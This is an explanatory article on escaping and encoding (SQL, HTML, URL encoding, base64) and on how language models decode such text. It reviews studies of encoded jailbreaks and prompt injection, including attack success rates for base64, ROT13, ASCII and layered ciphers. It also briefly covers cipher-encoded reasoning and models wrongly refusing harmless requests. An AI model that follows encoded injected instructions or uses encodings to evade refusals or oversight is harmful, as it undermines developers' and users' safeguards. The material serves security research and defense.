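# Language models as decoders: when escaped or encoded text becomes active again

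## What does escaping guarantee, and what does it assume about the reader?

Programs escape untrusted text so that they can pass it safely to other programs. Escaping rewrites the characters that have a special meaning to the receiving program, so that the receiving program treats them as ordinary text. For example, websites escape visitors' comments so that any HTML in them appears as text and does not alter the page. Encoding is a related technique that writes the same content in another alphabet or format, such as base64, by a public rule that anyone can reverse.

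Both techniques are older than large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Software that relies on the techniques to keep text harmless assumes that whatever reads the text next will follow fixed rules, as a browser does. But a language model has learned to read from examples, including a lot of code and web pages full of escapes. It may interpret escaped text as if it were unescaped and follow an instruction in it, or write the text back out in its active form.

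### Commands and data in one string

Programs often send each other strings in which some characters are instructions and others are content. MITRE's *CWE-116*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, gives the example of the line a browser sends to fetch a page: `GET /index.html HTTP/1.1`. `GET` is a command, `/index.html` is its argument, and `HTTP/1.1` is the protocol version. The server uses the spaces to tell these parts apart.

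An interpreter is a component that parses text and acts on it, such as a browser, database, terminal or command shell. A sink is the point where a program passes text to an interpreter. Control content is any part of the text that the interpreter acts on. Text is inert while the component holding it treats it as data.

Trouble starts when a stranger supplies part of the string. CERT.at's *Don't say "Jehova" to an LLM* (2025), an essay from an Austrian computer emergency response team, gives a database query written in SQL, the usual language for such queries:

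`select street from restaurants where name = 'Zur Post'`

The quotation marks show where the name begins and ends. If a user asks for Fred's Pizza and the program pastes that name in unchanged, the apostrophe ends the name after "Fred", and the database tries to read the rest as SQL and returns an error. In an injection attack, the user puts valid SQL after the apostrophe to add to the command.

The problem also occurs outside databases. CERT.at traces it to the American telephone network, which used a 2600 Hz tone to signal changes of state and carried it on the same line as callers' voices. A customer with a suitable whistle could produce the same tone, and the network would act on it.

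Banning the apostrophe works for some fields. If an ID number may contain only the digits 0 to 9, nobody can insert a command into it. But MITRE gives the example of the surname O'Reilly, which passes any sensible check for surnames and still can't go into the query unaltered. Removing the apostrophe would lower the risk but record the wrong name. Free text needs a way to keep its apostrophes without the database treating them as query syntax.

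### Four ways to rewrite text

Programming languages put text between quotation marks, and most of them use a backslash to mark a quotation mark that belongs to the text. The literal `"She said \"hello\""` stands for the words She said "hello". A backslash also starts the codes for characters that are awkward to type. `\n` is a line break, and in many languages `\u0041` is the letter A.

In HTML, `<` opens a markup tag, so an author who wants a visible less-than sign writes the entity `&lt;`. An early HTML standard, reproduced in Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *Data Characters*, gives the example `abc&lt;def`, which a browser parses as three pieces of data, `abc`, `<` and `def`, with no markup.

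Web addresses use percent-encoding, which writes a byte as a percent sign followed by two hexadecimal digits that give its value. A space becomes `%20`, so a file called "Laguna Beach" appears as `Laguna%20Beach` in an example from *URI Generic Syntax* (Berners-Lee, 2005), the standard for such addresses. The standard reserves characters such as `/`, `?` and `&` as possible separators, and a program must percent-encode them when they appear in data and could be mistaken for separators.

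Base64 has a different purpose. It lets arbitrary bytes travel through channels that accept only plain text. Josefsson (2006), in *The Base16, Base32, and Base64 Data Encodings*, specifies the procedure. The encoder takes three bytes at a time, which makes 24 bits, and regroups them into four lots of six. Six bits can express the numbers 0 to 63, and each number picks a character from a fixed table: capital letters for 0 to 25, small letters for 26 to 51, digits for 52 to 61, then `+` and `/`. For the text "Hi!" it goes like this:

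```
characters      H          i          !
byte values     72         105        33
8-bit groups    01001000   01101001   00100001
6-bit groups    010010   000110   100100   100001
table values    18       6        36       33
output          S        G        k        h
```

In base64, "Hi!" becomes "SGkh", and anyone with the table can decode it. If the input isn't a multiple of three bytes long, the encoder pads it with zero bits and marks the end with `=`. Base64 uses no key and doesn't keep the text secret. Josefsson warns that people have revealed passwords by publishing records of network traffic without realizing that the base64 in them was readable.

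Backslashes and HTML entities are escapes in the strict sense because each protects one kind of reader. A browser attaches no special meaning to `\"`, and a C compiler attaches none to `&lt;`. Base64 isn't specific to any reader. Its output contains no quotation marks or angle brackets, so most interpreters will pass over it, but decoding it restores any that were in the original text. Percent-encoding has some features of both. Everyday usage blurs the distinction between escaping and encoding. MITRE notes that some programming languages use the two terms interchangeably, and that the stated purpose of JavaScript's `escape` function is to encode.

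### The guarantee

Let x be the original text, E the function that escapes it, and D the decoding that the intended reader performs. Correct escaping means that

D(E(x)) = x

Escaping guarantees that the reader recovers exactly the text that went in, so O'Reilly is still O'Reilly. If E is the writer's escaping function and D is the reader's decoding function, then D(E(x)) = x for any text x. This equation alone does not establish safety, since base64 also satisfies it. The text remains data only if the reader applies D exactly once for each time the writer applied E and does not then parse the result as a command.

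A browser meets both conditions. It recognises a tag only from a literal `<`. When it decodes `&lt;`, it puts the resulting character directly into the page's text and never goes back to search that text for tags. Berners-Lee explicitly requires the same order for web addresses. A program must split an address into its components before decoding them, because otherwise data can be mistaken for a separator. For example, if a music site has a folder named AC/DC, it writes the name as `AC%2FDC`. A server that decodes the address before splitting it will read this as a folder called DC inside a folder called AC, rather than as one folder with a slash in its name.

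The guarantee can fail when a program decodes the text once more than the site allowed for. Suppose a visitor posts `<b>hello</b>` as a comment, using the HTML tag for bold type. The site escapes it to `&lt;b&gt;hello&lt;/b&gt;`, the browser decodes that once, and readers see the tags as plain characters. Now suppose the site's owner installs a plug-in that tidies up comments and decodes entities along the way. The browser receives `<b>hello</b>` and shows the word hello in bold, even though the site escaped the comment correctly and the browser parsed it correctly. Bold type is harmless, but tags that run scripts would get through the same way.

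It gets worse if a security check sits between two decodings. In HTML `&amp;` stands for an ampersand, so a visitor can escape a tag twice over before submitting it:

```
submitted text          &amp;lt;b&amp;gt;
after first decoding    &lt;b&gt;        (a filter looks for < and > and finds none)
after second decoding   <b>
```

This is double decoding. MITRE's *CWE-174* defines it as a product decoding the same input twice, which weakens any protection that operates between the two passes. The entry lists real cases, including forum software and a web browser.

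Decoding twice also corrupts harmless data. The percent sign introduces every percent-encoded byte, so a literal percent sign in an address has to become `%25`. A file name that contains the literal characters `%20` is therefore written as `%2520`. Decoding once restores the name, but decoding again turns those three characters into a space. For this reason, Berners-Lee forbids programs to encode or decode the same string more than once.

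### Three working rules

The first rule programmers have drawn from this is to canonicalise input before validating it, which means reducing all equivalent spellings to one standard form. Under the early HTML standard, `&lt;` and `&#60;` both yield a less-than sign, and so does `&lt` without its semicolon if a space follows. In web addresses, `%7E` is equivalent to `~`. In base64, the letter "f" encodes as `Zg==`, but one byte fills only eight of the twelve bits in two base64 characters, and a decoder that ignores the other four will also return "f" for `Zh==`. A filter that compares strings would treat `Zg==` and `Zh==` as different inputs. Josefsson therefore requires encoders to set the spare bits to zero and lets decoders reject anything else. UT Austin's *canonicalize validation*, a page of university security guidance, gives the general reason for the rule, which is that attackers can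 otherwise get past validation by encoding their data.

The second rule is never to decode twice. MITRE combines it with the first, advising developers to decode and canonicalise the input, then validate it, and make sure that the application does not decode it again. A second decoding could change the text after it was checked, and the check would no longer hold.

The third is to escape for the specific sink. MITRE describes a program that escapes a user's name for HTML, then uses the result in both a greeting on a web page and a shell command. The escaping works on the web page. But the HTML escape for an apostrophe ends in a semicolon, which the shell treats as a separator between commands, so an attacker can insert a semicolon into the shell command by typing only an apostrophe.

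Escaping can also miss a character that only the receiving program treats as special. In another of MITRE's examples, the front end of a chat service checks whether a user may issue a command, percent-encodes the message and sends it to the back end. The back end accepts several commands on one line, separated by vertical bars. If the encoding function doesn't encode the bar, an ordinary user can send a chat message with an administrator's command after the bar, and the front end checks only the part before it.

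OWASP, a software security non-profit, advises developers in *Encode and Escape Data* to apply output encoding just before sending content to the target system, because the program then knows what that system is. A terminal is also a target system with its own control codes, and MITRE's *CWE-150* advises developers to neutralise or strip these codes from a language model's output before it reaches the terminal.

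### Parameterised queries

The rules ask a lot of programmers, who have to choose the right E at every sink and never forget one. For databases there is something better. OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* lists four defences and puts escaping all user input last, with the label "strongly discouraged". It calls the method frail and declines to guarantee that it will stop every injection. First on the list is the parameterised query, a command whose structure the database fixes before any user data arrives. The programmer writes the query with a placeholder:

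`select street from restaurants where name = ?`

PostgreSQL's *Extended Query Overview*, from the manual of a widely used database, describes three steps. The database first parses the text of the query and creates a prepared statement, which may still lack values. It then fills in the values, which is called binding, and finally runs the query. The database has already worked out what the command is when it receives "Fred's Pizza", so it compares the whole name, apostrophe included, with the names in the table. If the user types a piece of SQL, the database looks for a restaurant with that name and most likely finds none. The programmer needs neither E nor D, because nothing parses the value as part of the command.

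A placeholder can stand for a value, but not for a table name, a column name or the sort order. For those, OWASP recommends that the code choose from a fixed list of permitted options. The protection covers only the one query. If another program later reads the stored name from the database and pastes it into a web page or a second query, injection is possible again.

Similarly, CERT.at recommends that a program start another program directly and pass the arguments as a list of separate strings, so that no shell parses them. It advises against trying to escape every character that a shell treats as special.

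### The language model as a reader

A language model takes in a single sequence of tokens and continues it. Tokens are numbered fragments of text, often a word or part of a word. A chat application assembles the sequence from the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's messages, the model's earlier replies, and often outside material, such as an e-mail the user wants summarised.

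Role delimiters mark where the system's, the user's or the assistant's turn begins. In some formats they are ordinary text, such as a word and a colon, so anyone can type one. Other formats reserve special tokens. The software that prepares the prompt can refuse to produce these from a user's text, which prevents users from forging a delimiter directly. But a reserved token still arrives in the same stream as everything else, and it has an effect because training taught the model to treat the text after it in a certain way. Unlike the database, which fixes the structure in its parse step, the model has no separate parser to do this beforehand.

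Neither of the two conditions on the reader holds for a language model. Nobody has declared how many times a model applies D, or even which D. Given "SGkh", it might ignore the string as meaningless, explain that it is base64, or return the greeting, depending on the model and the surrounding text. The same model may also respond differently from one run to the next, which is why MITRE's *CWE-1427*, the catalogue's entry on building prompts from untrusted input, tells developers to run each test case several times. A model also has no stage after which it stops parsing text for commands, so if it works out what an encoded passage means, it can respond to that meaning too.

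A more basic difficulty arises before anyone encodes anything. Escaping works on characters that have a special meaning, and an instruction in English does not need any. CERT.at tells of a chief executive who received a phishing e-mail and forwarded it to a secretary with the words "please handle this". The executive wanted the secretary to check whether it was genuine, but the secretary thought the request was to do what the e-mail demanded. Changing the punctuation would not have prevented the misunderstanding. CERT.at asks whether anyone has formally defined how quoting should work for language models, and says it has not seen an equivalent of SQL's prepared statement. Security specialists disagree about how far the comparison with SQL injection holds.

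In an example from MITRE, an application uses a model to explain the difference between two entries in the weakness catalogue. It pastes two identifiers from the user into a prompt, then escapes the model's reply for HTML and prints it. The escaping protects the browser but not the prompt, so a user who follows the second identifier with a request for pirate verse about a parrot gets the verse. MITRE's fix is to accept an identifier only if it consists of "CWE-" followed by digits. This works for the same reason that a digits-only ID field works, but it doesn't help an application whose purpose is to take in free text. The entry containing this example also rates removing "intentionally misleading or dangerous characters" from user input as highly effective. That seems too hopeful, because the parrot request contains only letters and ordinary punctuation.

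The parrot is a case of prompt injection, in which a model follows untrusted text as an instruction against the wishes of the developer or the user. The injection is indirect when the text arrives in outside content, such as a web page the model reads for the user, who may well be the victim. A jailbreak is an input that a user gives a model to make it do something its safety training should make it refuse. Encoding can disguise what the user is asking for in a jailbreak, or hide that the text contains a request at all in an injection. MITRE also distinguishes the two, and warns that jailbreaks and indirect injections may have a different root cause from a badly constructed prompt.

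Developers often add a guard, a separate filter or classifier that checks the main model's input or output. An input guard is in the same position as the HTML filter in the double decoding example. It checks the text as it arrives, but the model may then decode that text again.

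## How do language models read encoded text, and how reliably?

Language models learn to read encoded text during training, and how well they read it depends on the encoding, the model and what the hidden text says.

### Learning from the web

A language model learns by predicting the next token in a huge collection of text, much of it from the internet. *LLMs Understand Base64*, a 2024 blog post by Florian Hartmann, points out that web developers use base64 all the time, for example to embed images in pages, and that many tutorials explain how it works. Suppose a tutorial prints "SGkh" and then the text it stands for, "Hi!". A model that can decode base64 will give "Hi!" a much higher probability than one that can't. Training adjusts the model to predict better, so each page like this pushes it a little towards decoding.

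Text in other encodings also appears near its plain form. Source code containing a string with backslash escapes may be followed by the program's output. A page whose address ends in `Laguna%20Beach` probably has "Laguna Beach" in its heading. ROT13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places along in the alphabet, is popular on web forums. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) note that forum users hide puzzle hints and spoilers with it.

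Memorising common fragments gets a model only part of the way with base64, because the encoder cuts the text into groups of three bytes without regard to where words begin:

```
cat       Y2F0
bobcat    Ym9iY2F0
scat      c2NhdA==
vacate    dmFjYXRl
```

Base64 encodes English text three characters at a time, so a word's code depends on where the word falls in those groups. The code for "cat" is `Y2F0`, and it appears in the encoding of "bobcat" because exactly three letters come before "cat". In "scat" and "vacate", "cat" is split across two groups, and `Y2F0` never appears. A model therefore has to store several versions of each common word or learn something closer to the procedure itself.

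### Looking inside

In 2023, interpretability researchers at Anthropic broke down the internal activity of a very small, one-layer language model into "features", patterns that each tend to respond to one kind of text. One feature responded to base64 when they split the activity into 512 features, and three did when they split it into 4,096. Of those three, one responded more to letters and another more to digits. The third, whose pattern was not obvious at first, responded to base64 that decodes to readable text, such as the token `ICAgICAg`, which decodes to six spaces. When the researchers artificially activated a base64 feature, the model wrote base64.

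So even a tiny model could distinguish base64-encoded text from other base64-encoded data. That falls short of decoding the text, and there is much less evidence about how large models do that.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unread or Unenforced?*, show how easily such evidence can mislead. They studied two guards built on small open models. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to tell harmful requests from harmless ones in plain text, then applied it to the same requests in 19 encodings. If the probe still worked, the guard had presumably recovered the content. It seemed to work on 17 encodings in one guard and 12 in the other, but it was partly measuring length, because the harmful requests were longer on average (86 characters against 74) and every encoding preserved the difference. Correcting for length reduced the counts to six and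 seven, and a stricter baseline reduced them to four in each guard. All four were light disguises that leave the words largely intact, such as invisible characters between the letters. For base64 and the letter ciphers, the researchers conclude only that their probe couldn't detect decoding, not that the guards failed to decode.

### Reading at sight

A model can interpret an encoded string in three ways. It can answer at once, in which case any decoding happens inside the network. It can write out the decoding piece by piece before answering. If the developer has given it tools, it can also pass the string to an ordinary decoding program, which is the only exact method of the three.

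*Base64Bench*, a side project from a research training programme in October 2025, measured how well models encode and decode base64 without tools or written reasoning. The test used 1,700 generated texts of 34 kinds, from "Hello World" to long runs of random characters. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 75.9% exactly right, Claude Sonnet 4 got 73.7%, and GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting got 65.8%. Many of the failures were near misses. When answers at least 95% similar to the correct one also counted, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose to 91.6%.

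The random strings are the most informative part of the test, since no model can have seen them before. Claude 3.7 Sonnet decoded strings of about 130 random characters perfectly 58% of the time, which the author takes as a sign that the larger models have learned at least part of the algorithm. Small models managed common words and technical phrases but struggled with random characters, which looks more like memorization. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the only model to decode anything once the strings reached about 800 random characters. The test may understate what the best models of the time could do, because it left out three newer Claude models that refused the task or set off safety filters too often.

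Scores have since risen. In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (2026), a Claude model recovered 86 of 87 base64 messages, and GPT and Gemini models each recovered all 87. In hexadecimal, which writes each byte as two digits from 0 to f, the Claude model recovered 53 of 56 messages and the other two each recovered 55.

Small models still decode far less reliably. Zhang and colleagues asked the two models underlying their guards to decode requests into plain text, and counted near matches as successes. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct never succeeded on 12 of the 19 encodings, and Mistral-7B-Instruct never succeeded on 14.

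### Common ciphers and likely sentences

Shift ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, are a good test of how a model decodes text. The procedure is the same for all 25 shifts, but people use some far more than others. McCoy and colleagues took 100 sentences from a news site, encoded them with every shift from 1 to 25, and asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to decode them. Each prompt named the shift and gave an example.

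GPT-4 decoded 82% of the sentences whose letters had been shifted by one place, 76% with a shift of three and 50% with a shift of 13. With every other shift it decoded less than 3%, including 2% with a shift of two, although a person who can shift letters by one and by three can also shift them by two. One, three and 13 are the most common shifts in C4, a large sample of web text. Tutorials often start with a shift of one, Julius Caesar used three, and ROT13 uses 13.

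Accuracy also depended on the hidden text. The researchers made a second set of sentences by swapping in unlikely words, and a third by shuffling the words of the second. On ROT13, GPT-4's accuracy was 51% for the natural sentences and 13% for the shuffled ones, although the cipher converts each letter the same way whatever the surrounding text.

McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule. If c is the coded text and x a candidate for the plain text, then

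P(x | c) ∝ P(c | x) × P(x)

P(x) is how likely the text x is in general, and P(c | x) is how likely x is to produce the code c. For an exact decoder, P(c | x) is zero for every candidate but one, so P(x) makes no difference. A model has learned P(c | x) only approximately, so several candidates remain possible, and P(x) helps to choose among them. One of the test sentences ended with the words "a bridge of their owl". Suppose P(c | x) is nine times higher for "owl" than for "own", but P(x) is a thousand times higher for "own". Multiplying the two gives odds of about 111 to one for "own". GPT-4 answered "own", and in another sentence it turned "otters" into "others". The researchers don't claim that a model calculates the two terms separately, only that its errors follow this pattern.

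The less well a model has learned a cipher, the more it relies on guessing likely text. With ROT13, GPT-4's answers were on average 3.4 single-character edits away from the correct sentence. With a shift of ten, they were 68.4 edits away, and some were famous quotations. GPT-4 decoded a sentence about a university professor as the opening of Hamlet's soliloquy. Words from the instructions also appeared in the answers. In a prompt about ciphers, "This decision" at the start of a sentence was decoded as "This decryption".

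GPT-4 is long out of date, so these percentages are a poor guide to which ciphers a current model can read. But *Base64Bench* tested newer models on a different encoding two years later and found a similar divide between familiar and random text.

### Writing out the steps

In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) asked GPT-4 to decode seven-letter strings written in shift ciphers. It scored zero on most shifts when it answered immediately, but its average rose to 32% when it first wrote out each letter's decoding. The gain disappeared when the researchers told the model to write an asterisk in place of each decoded letter and only think of the answer.

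GPT-4's final answer often differed from what its written steps spelled out. With ROT13, it got 70 out of 100 common words right, but in 55 of those 70 cases it had written down at least one wrong letter and then corrected the error in its answer. With improbable strings, the same habit led to wrong answers. GPT-4 wrote out all the letters correctly for 16 of 100 strings, then gave a different final answer for nine of those 16.

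The problem wasn't the arithmetic. When Prabhakar and colleagues posed the same task with numbers in place of letters, GPT-4 was almost perfect.

Many chat models now write out their reasoning without being asked. Invent with Python (2026), a programming website, sent models a ROT13 sentence that asked whether they understood it and told them to call the writer Christopher if they did. Nothing in the message identified the cipher or told the models to decode it. OpenAI's Instant 5.2 replied "Yes, Christopher" after seven seconds. A DeepSeek model took 21 seconds. In its reasoning, it wrote that the text might be ROT13 and worked through the letters one at a time to check, and it then also did what the sentence asked.

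Reading a cipher is easier for a model than reasoning in one. Guo, an Anthropic fellow, taught models to reason in ciphers while solving mathematics problems. This reasoning improved their answers only when the cipher was very simple. It didn't help with moderately difficult ciphers, even ones the models could translate into English. *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* (2025) reports that four open-weight models all failed to reason in legible ROT13 when prompted, even to name the capital of Hawaii, although Claude 3.5 Haiku could do it. These results suggest that a model usually recovers the plain meaning of an encoded instruction before acting on it.

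### Running a decoder

Guessing likely words is little help when a transformation requires exact calculation on every byte. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for IoC Recovery under Adversarial Code Obfuscation* (2026) tested whether models could find security clues in disguised code. Most models found every clue when the code was restructured. When the code used XOR, which combines each byte with a byte of a key, most missed over 95% of the clues, even though their input included the key. The failure rate was nearly the same for AES, a much stronger form of encryption, so the difficulty of breaking the cipher wasn't the obstacle. Grok was an exception and found all the clues.

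An ordinary program can undo XOR instantly if it has the key. *SCRIPTIOC-BENCH* (2026), a test of malware analysis, gives models decoders for base64, hexadecimal, URL encoding and several other formats, and its instructions state that "guessed decodings are not acceptable". *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) includes a test of when a model needs a decoder. The cases range from Morse code for "SOS", which a model can read unaided, to custom ciphers that are unreadable without their definition.

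A decoding tool accurately decodes whatever string it receives, but the model still has to notice that the text is encoded, pick the right tool, copy the string without an error and report the result faithfully. The model may also make up a tool's output without running the tool. *Base64Bench* began when its author asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to write a fictional transcript of a software agent at work. The transcript showed the agent running a short program to encode some data in base64, followed by the program's output. The output looked just like a real encoder's, but no program had run, and Gemini had generated the text token by token. When the author decoded it, most of the data was there, but a hyphen had replaced an underscore and a long cryptographic key contained many wrong characters.

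### Encodings that nobody announced

A conventional decoder needs either a specified format or a fixed rule for detecting it. Language models can often identify the format from the text, as they did with the ROT13 message to Christopher.

*Why does Claude Speak Byzantine Music Notation?* (2025) tested whether a model could decode text without writing out its reasoning. The author shifted every character of a message by the same distance in Unicode, the standard that assigns each character a number, and asked for the decoded text without revealing the distance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could infer small shifts, and its success fell as they grew, though the test used only six messages per shift. However, it was also almost perfect at one very large shift, which turns English letters into Byzantine musical symbols.

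*À la recherche du sens perdu* (Erziev, 2025) had described the same phenomenon and searched for more cases. Erziev prepared more than 4,000 ways to move ordinary letters into obscure parts of Unicode and used them to encode a harmless instruction, to say "abracadabra". He tested 14 models, some on only part of the set. With no hint that there was anything to decipher, Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed the instruction in 301 of the encodings and Claude 3.5 Haiku in 90. Only 65 encodings worked on both. This makes it hard to predict what a new model can read by testing an older one, even from the same company.

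No tutorial teaches these encodings, and Erziev suggests that models may be able to read them because of how the tokeniser splits unusual characters. In at least one public tokeniser, for example, most of the relevant musical symbols become three tokens. The first two are always the same, and the third follows the order of the alphabet. A model that ignored the repeated tokens would be left with a simple substitution. Erziev calls the idea pure speculation, and it doesn't explain why a model would learn the right substitution.

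Models can't infer every encoding from a few examples. *Rashid* (2026) gave models a few examples of invented substitution ciphers, presented as new languages, and found it "vanishingly unlikely" that the models were internally deciphering the text. A substitution cipher with an arbitrary alphabet has an enormous number of possible keys, and a few sentences don't provide enough letter statistics to find the right one.

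### URL encoding and HTML entities

Almost all of these measurements concern base64, hexadecimal, letter ciphers or unusual Unicode. Researchers have tested URL encoding and HTML entities far less, though websites rely heavily on both to keep untrusted text inert. *SCRIPTIOC-BENCH* covers URL encoding, but it supplies a decoder, so it doesn't measure how well a model reads the format unaided. Zhang and colleagues included Unicode escapes among their 19 encodings, but tested only small models.

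Large models can probably read URL encoding and HTML escaping without difficulty. Base64 changes every letter of a sentence, but these formats usually leave most letters unchanged. `Laguna%20Beach` is easy to read, and `&lt;b&gt;` presumably appears in many HTML tutorials next to an explanation of what it means. If someone percent-encodes every letter, the result is hexadecimal with percent signs, and the best models read hexadecimal well. But this is an inference from similar formats, and it doesn't establish an error rate or show how often a model would confuse text escaped once with text escaped twice.

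### Damaged input

In base64, "Hello world" is `SGVsbG8gd29ybGQ=`. If the first character goes missing, the error is obvious. A strict decoder rejects the string because its length is no longer a multiple of four, and a lenient decoder regroups the remaining characters and returns gibberish.

A reader commenting on *Base64Bench* gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a long base64 passage with several errors, and the model returned fluent English. It corrected some typos in the underlying text and left others. Near the beginning, where the damage had garbled the word "CTENIDAE", it wrote "CANDIDATE". The reader also reports that shifting characters out of alignment barely affects models' output, though it turns a conventional decoder's output to nonsense. This is one person's experience, but we would expect a likely word to replace an unlikely one from the shift-cipher experiments.

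"CANDIDATE" is worse than gibberish for anyone relying on the decoded text, because it doesn't look wrong. The repair also affects security checks, because a program that runs a strict decoder on incoming text may get an error from a string that a model can still read as a sentence.

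## Do encoded requests get past a model's refusals?

Encoded requests have often got past a model's refusals, though the rate depends on the model, the encoding and the rest of the prompt. In 2023, GPT-4 refused almost all of a set of harmful requests in plain English but answered about a third of them in base64. A later OpenAI model decoded base64 perfectly and answered far fewer harmful requests in it, but researchers had more success against that model with less familiar ciphers.

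### Mismatched generalisation

A chatbot gets most of its abilities from pretraining on a vast collection of text. Later safety training uses much less data and teaches the model to refuse certain requests. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) argued that a model's abilities extend to kinds of input that its refusals don't cover, which they call mismatched generalisation. For example, a model learns from the web to follow instructions in base64, but its safety training probably contains no harmful requests in base64, so it can answer such requests but has never learned to refuse them.

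They contrast it with competing objectives, where the model can read the request but something else in the prompt, such as a role to play, makes it more likely to help. Many jailbreaks use both, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect comes from the encoding.

*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) describes the same gap as overfitting, meaning that a model learns to refuse the patterns in its safety data and little beyond them. This explanation is popular but hard to confirm. Wei and colleagues couldn't inspect how OpenAI and Anthropic had trained their models, and describe their evidence as indirect. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called the explanation a hypothesis and described the causes as insufficiently understood.

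### Base64 in 2023

Wei and colleagues tested 32 harmful requests. They took half from OpenAI's evaluation of GPT-4 and adapted the other half from Anthropic's red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The researchers read every response and labelled it as a refusal, an on-topic answer or unclear. They counted any on-topic answer, however poor, as a successful attack.

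GPT-4 answered 34% of the base64-encoded requests and refused the rest, while Claude v1.3 answered 38%. When the requests were in plain English, GPT-4 answered one of the 32 and Claude answered none. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model, answered only 3% of the base64 requests, mainly because it couldn't read them, and 91% of its responses were unclear.

Wei and colleagues concluded that making models larger would not solve the problem and might make it worse, because safety training has to cover each new ability. For example, GPT-4 was poor at ROT13, and 62% of its responses to requests in that cipher were unclear, but the researchers suggested that GPT-5 might read it reliably.

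Another of their results fits the theory less well. The 34% and 38% figures come from the strongest of four base64 variants. With the other three, GPT-4 answered between 6% and 16% of the requests, and Claude answered no more than 3%. If unfamiliar text were enough to stop a model from refusing, every variant that encoded the request should have worked about equally well. Adding jailbreaks that exploit competing objectives raised the rate on GPT-4 to as high as 94%.

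### More ciphers, and a control without one

Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe*, ran a larger test with a framework called CipherChat. They gave the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 199 queries in each of 11 categories of unsafe content, in English and Chinese. GPT-4 also judged whether each answer was unsafe. People who checked its verdicts on the crime queries found them 96.3% accurate.

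The most effective English encoding was ASCII, which writes each character as a number. With ASCII, GPT-4 gave unsafe answers to 72.1% of queries and GPT-3.5 to 23.7%, averaged over the 11 categories. On the crime queries, GPT-4's rate was 68.3% with ASCII, 73.4% with a Caesar cipher and 55.3% with Morse code. GPT-3.5 gave no sensible replies in Morse code or the Caesar cipher. Neither model gave an unsafe answer to the crime queries in plain English.

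The prompts also contained examples of unsafe answers, however, and GPT-4's high rate of unsafe answers with ASCII depended on both the encoding and these examples. Removing the examples lowered the rate from 68.3% to 6.5%, and replacing them with harmless ones lowered it to 2.0%. With harmless examples, the rate was still 25.6% for the Caesar cipher and 39.7% for Morse code. Unsafe examples in plain English, with no mention of ciphers, produced a rate of only 1.0%.

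Yuan and colleagues also tested messages in ordinary English, with surrounding instructions that described the conversation as being in cipher. GPT-4 gave unsafe answers to 70.9% of the crime queries, about as often as with real ciphers. Mismatched generalisation can't explain this if it means that safety training had never covered that kind of text. If the idea is broadened to include unfamiliar situations, almost any successful jailbreak would count as evidence for it.

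In 2023, at least one model, Claude 2, could already read an encoding and refuse harmful requests in it. It gave sensible replies in ASCII 96% of the time, and none of them were unsafe.

### Ciphers that a model has not met

Safety training could include examples in base64, but nobody can list every possible cipher in advance. In *When "Competency" in Reasoning Opens the Door to Vulnerability* (2024), Handa, Zhang and colleagues compared common encodings with rare and invented ones. They tested four models on 50 requests from AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful prompts. For each encoding, they recorded how often the model decoded the request and how often GPT-4o-mini judged its answer unsafe.

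GPT-4o decoded every base64 request and gave unsafe answers to 10%. With ROT13, it decoded 98% and gave unsafe answers to 24%. With a word-substitution cipher the researchers devised, it decoded 98% and gave unsafe answers to 40%. This is good evidence for Wei and colleagues' theory, because GPT-4o decoded all three formats almost perfectly but refused less often when the format was less familiar. Layering two ciphers raised GPT-4o's highest rate of unsafe answers to 78%. The other three models could rarely decode the layered text, and their highest rates were lower than with a single cipher.

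Results for the other models are less consistent. Gemini 1.5 Flash gave unsafe answers to 46% of the base64 requests, against 8% in plain English. Llama 3.1 70B gave them to 44% in base64 and 48% in plain English, so encoding did not increase its unsafe answers. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe answers to 66% of the plain requests but only 16% of the base64 requests, none of which it could decode. A test using only base64 would rank it second-safest of the four models, although it was the least safe in plain English.

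A model can give an unsafe answer without decoding the whole request. When Handa and colleagues spelled the words in requests backwards, Gemini fully decoded only 8% of the requests but gave unsafe answers to 66%. They read some of the responses and found that models had worked out the meaning from fragments.

They also checked whether models were reacting to alarming words or to the request's meaning. They rewrote all 50 requests to be harmless but kept the alarming words, for example by asking how to neutralise a poison. With the word-substitution cipher, Gemini wrongly treated 16% of these as unsafe, the highest rate in the test. Models that refuse more encoded text may therefore also refuse more innocent requests.

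Base64 worked less well for Handa and colleagues than in earlier studies, and they believe this is because developers have added common encodings to their safety training. That would explain why its success rate was 34% on GPT-4 and 10% on GPT-4o. But they inferred the explanation from success rates, and the two studies used different requests and judges.

### Three places where an attack can fail

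When an attack fails, a filter may have blocked the text, the model may have failed to decode it, or the model may have understood it and refused. *RoguePrompt* (Tafreshian, 2025) describes a test that separated these cases. For each attempt, Tafreshian recorded whether the text passed moderation, whether the model recovered the original request, and whether it carried the request out. The test ran in April and May 2025 on GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, using 313 prompts from StrongREJECT, a collection of requests that models normally refuse.

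For the study's own method, the averages were 93.93%, 79.02% and 70.18%. For plain base64 they were 93.40%, 93.29% and 16.83%. Each stage depends on the one before it, so the final rate is a product:

P(carried out) = P(passed) × P(recovered, given passed) × P(carried out, given recovered)

Dividing each of Tafreshian's figures by the one before it shows where each method's attempts failed. The third row shows one of the study's comparison methods, an appeal to authority in plain language.

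| Method | Passed | Recovered, if passed | Carried out, if recovered | Final rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The study's own method | 93.9% | 84.1% | 88.8% | 70.2% |
| Base64 | 93.4% | 99.9% | 18.0% | 16.8% |
| Appeal to authority | 63.7% | 80.9% | 48.8% | 25.1% |

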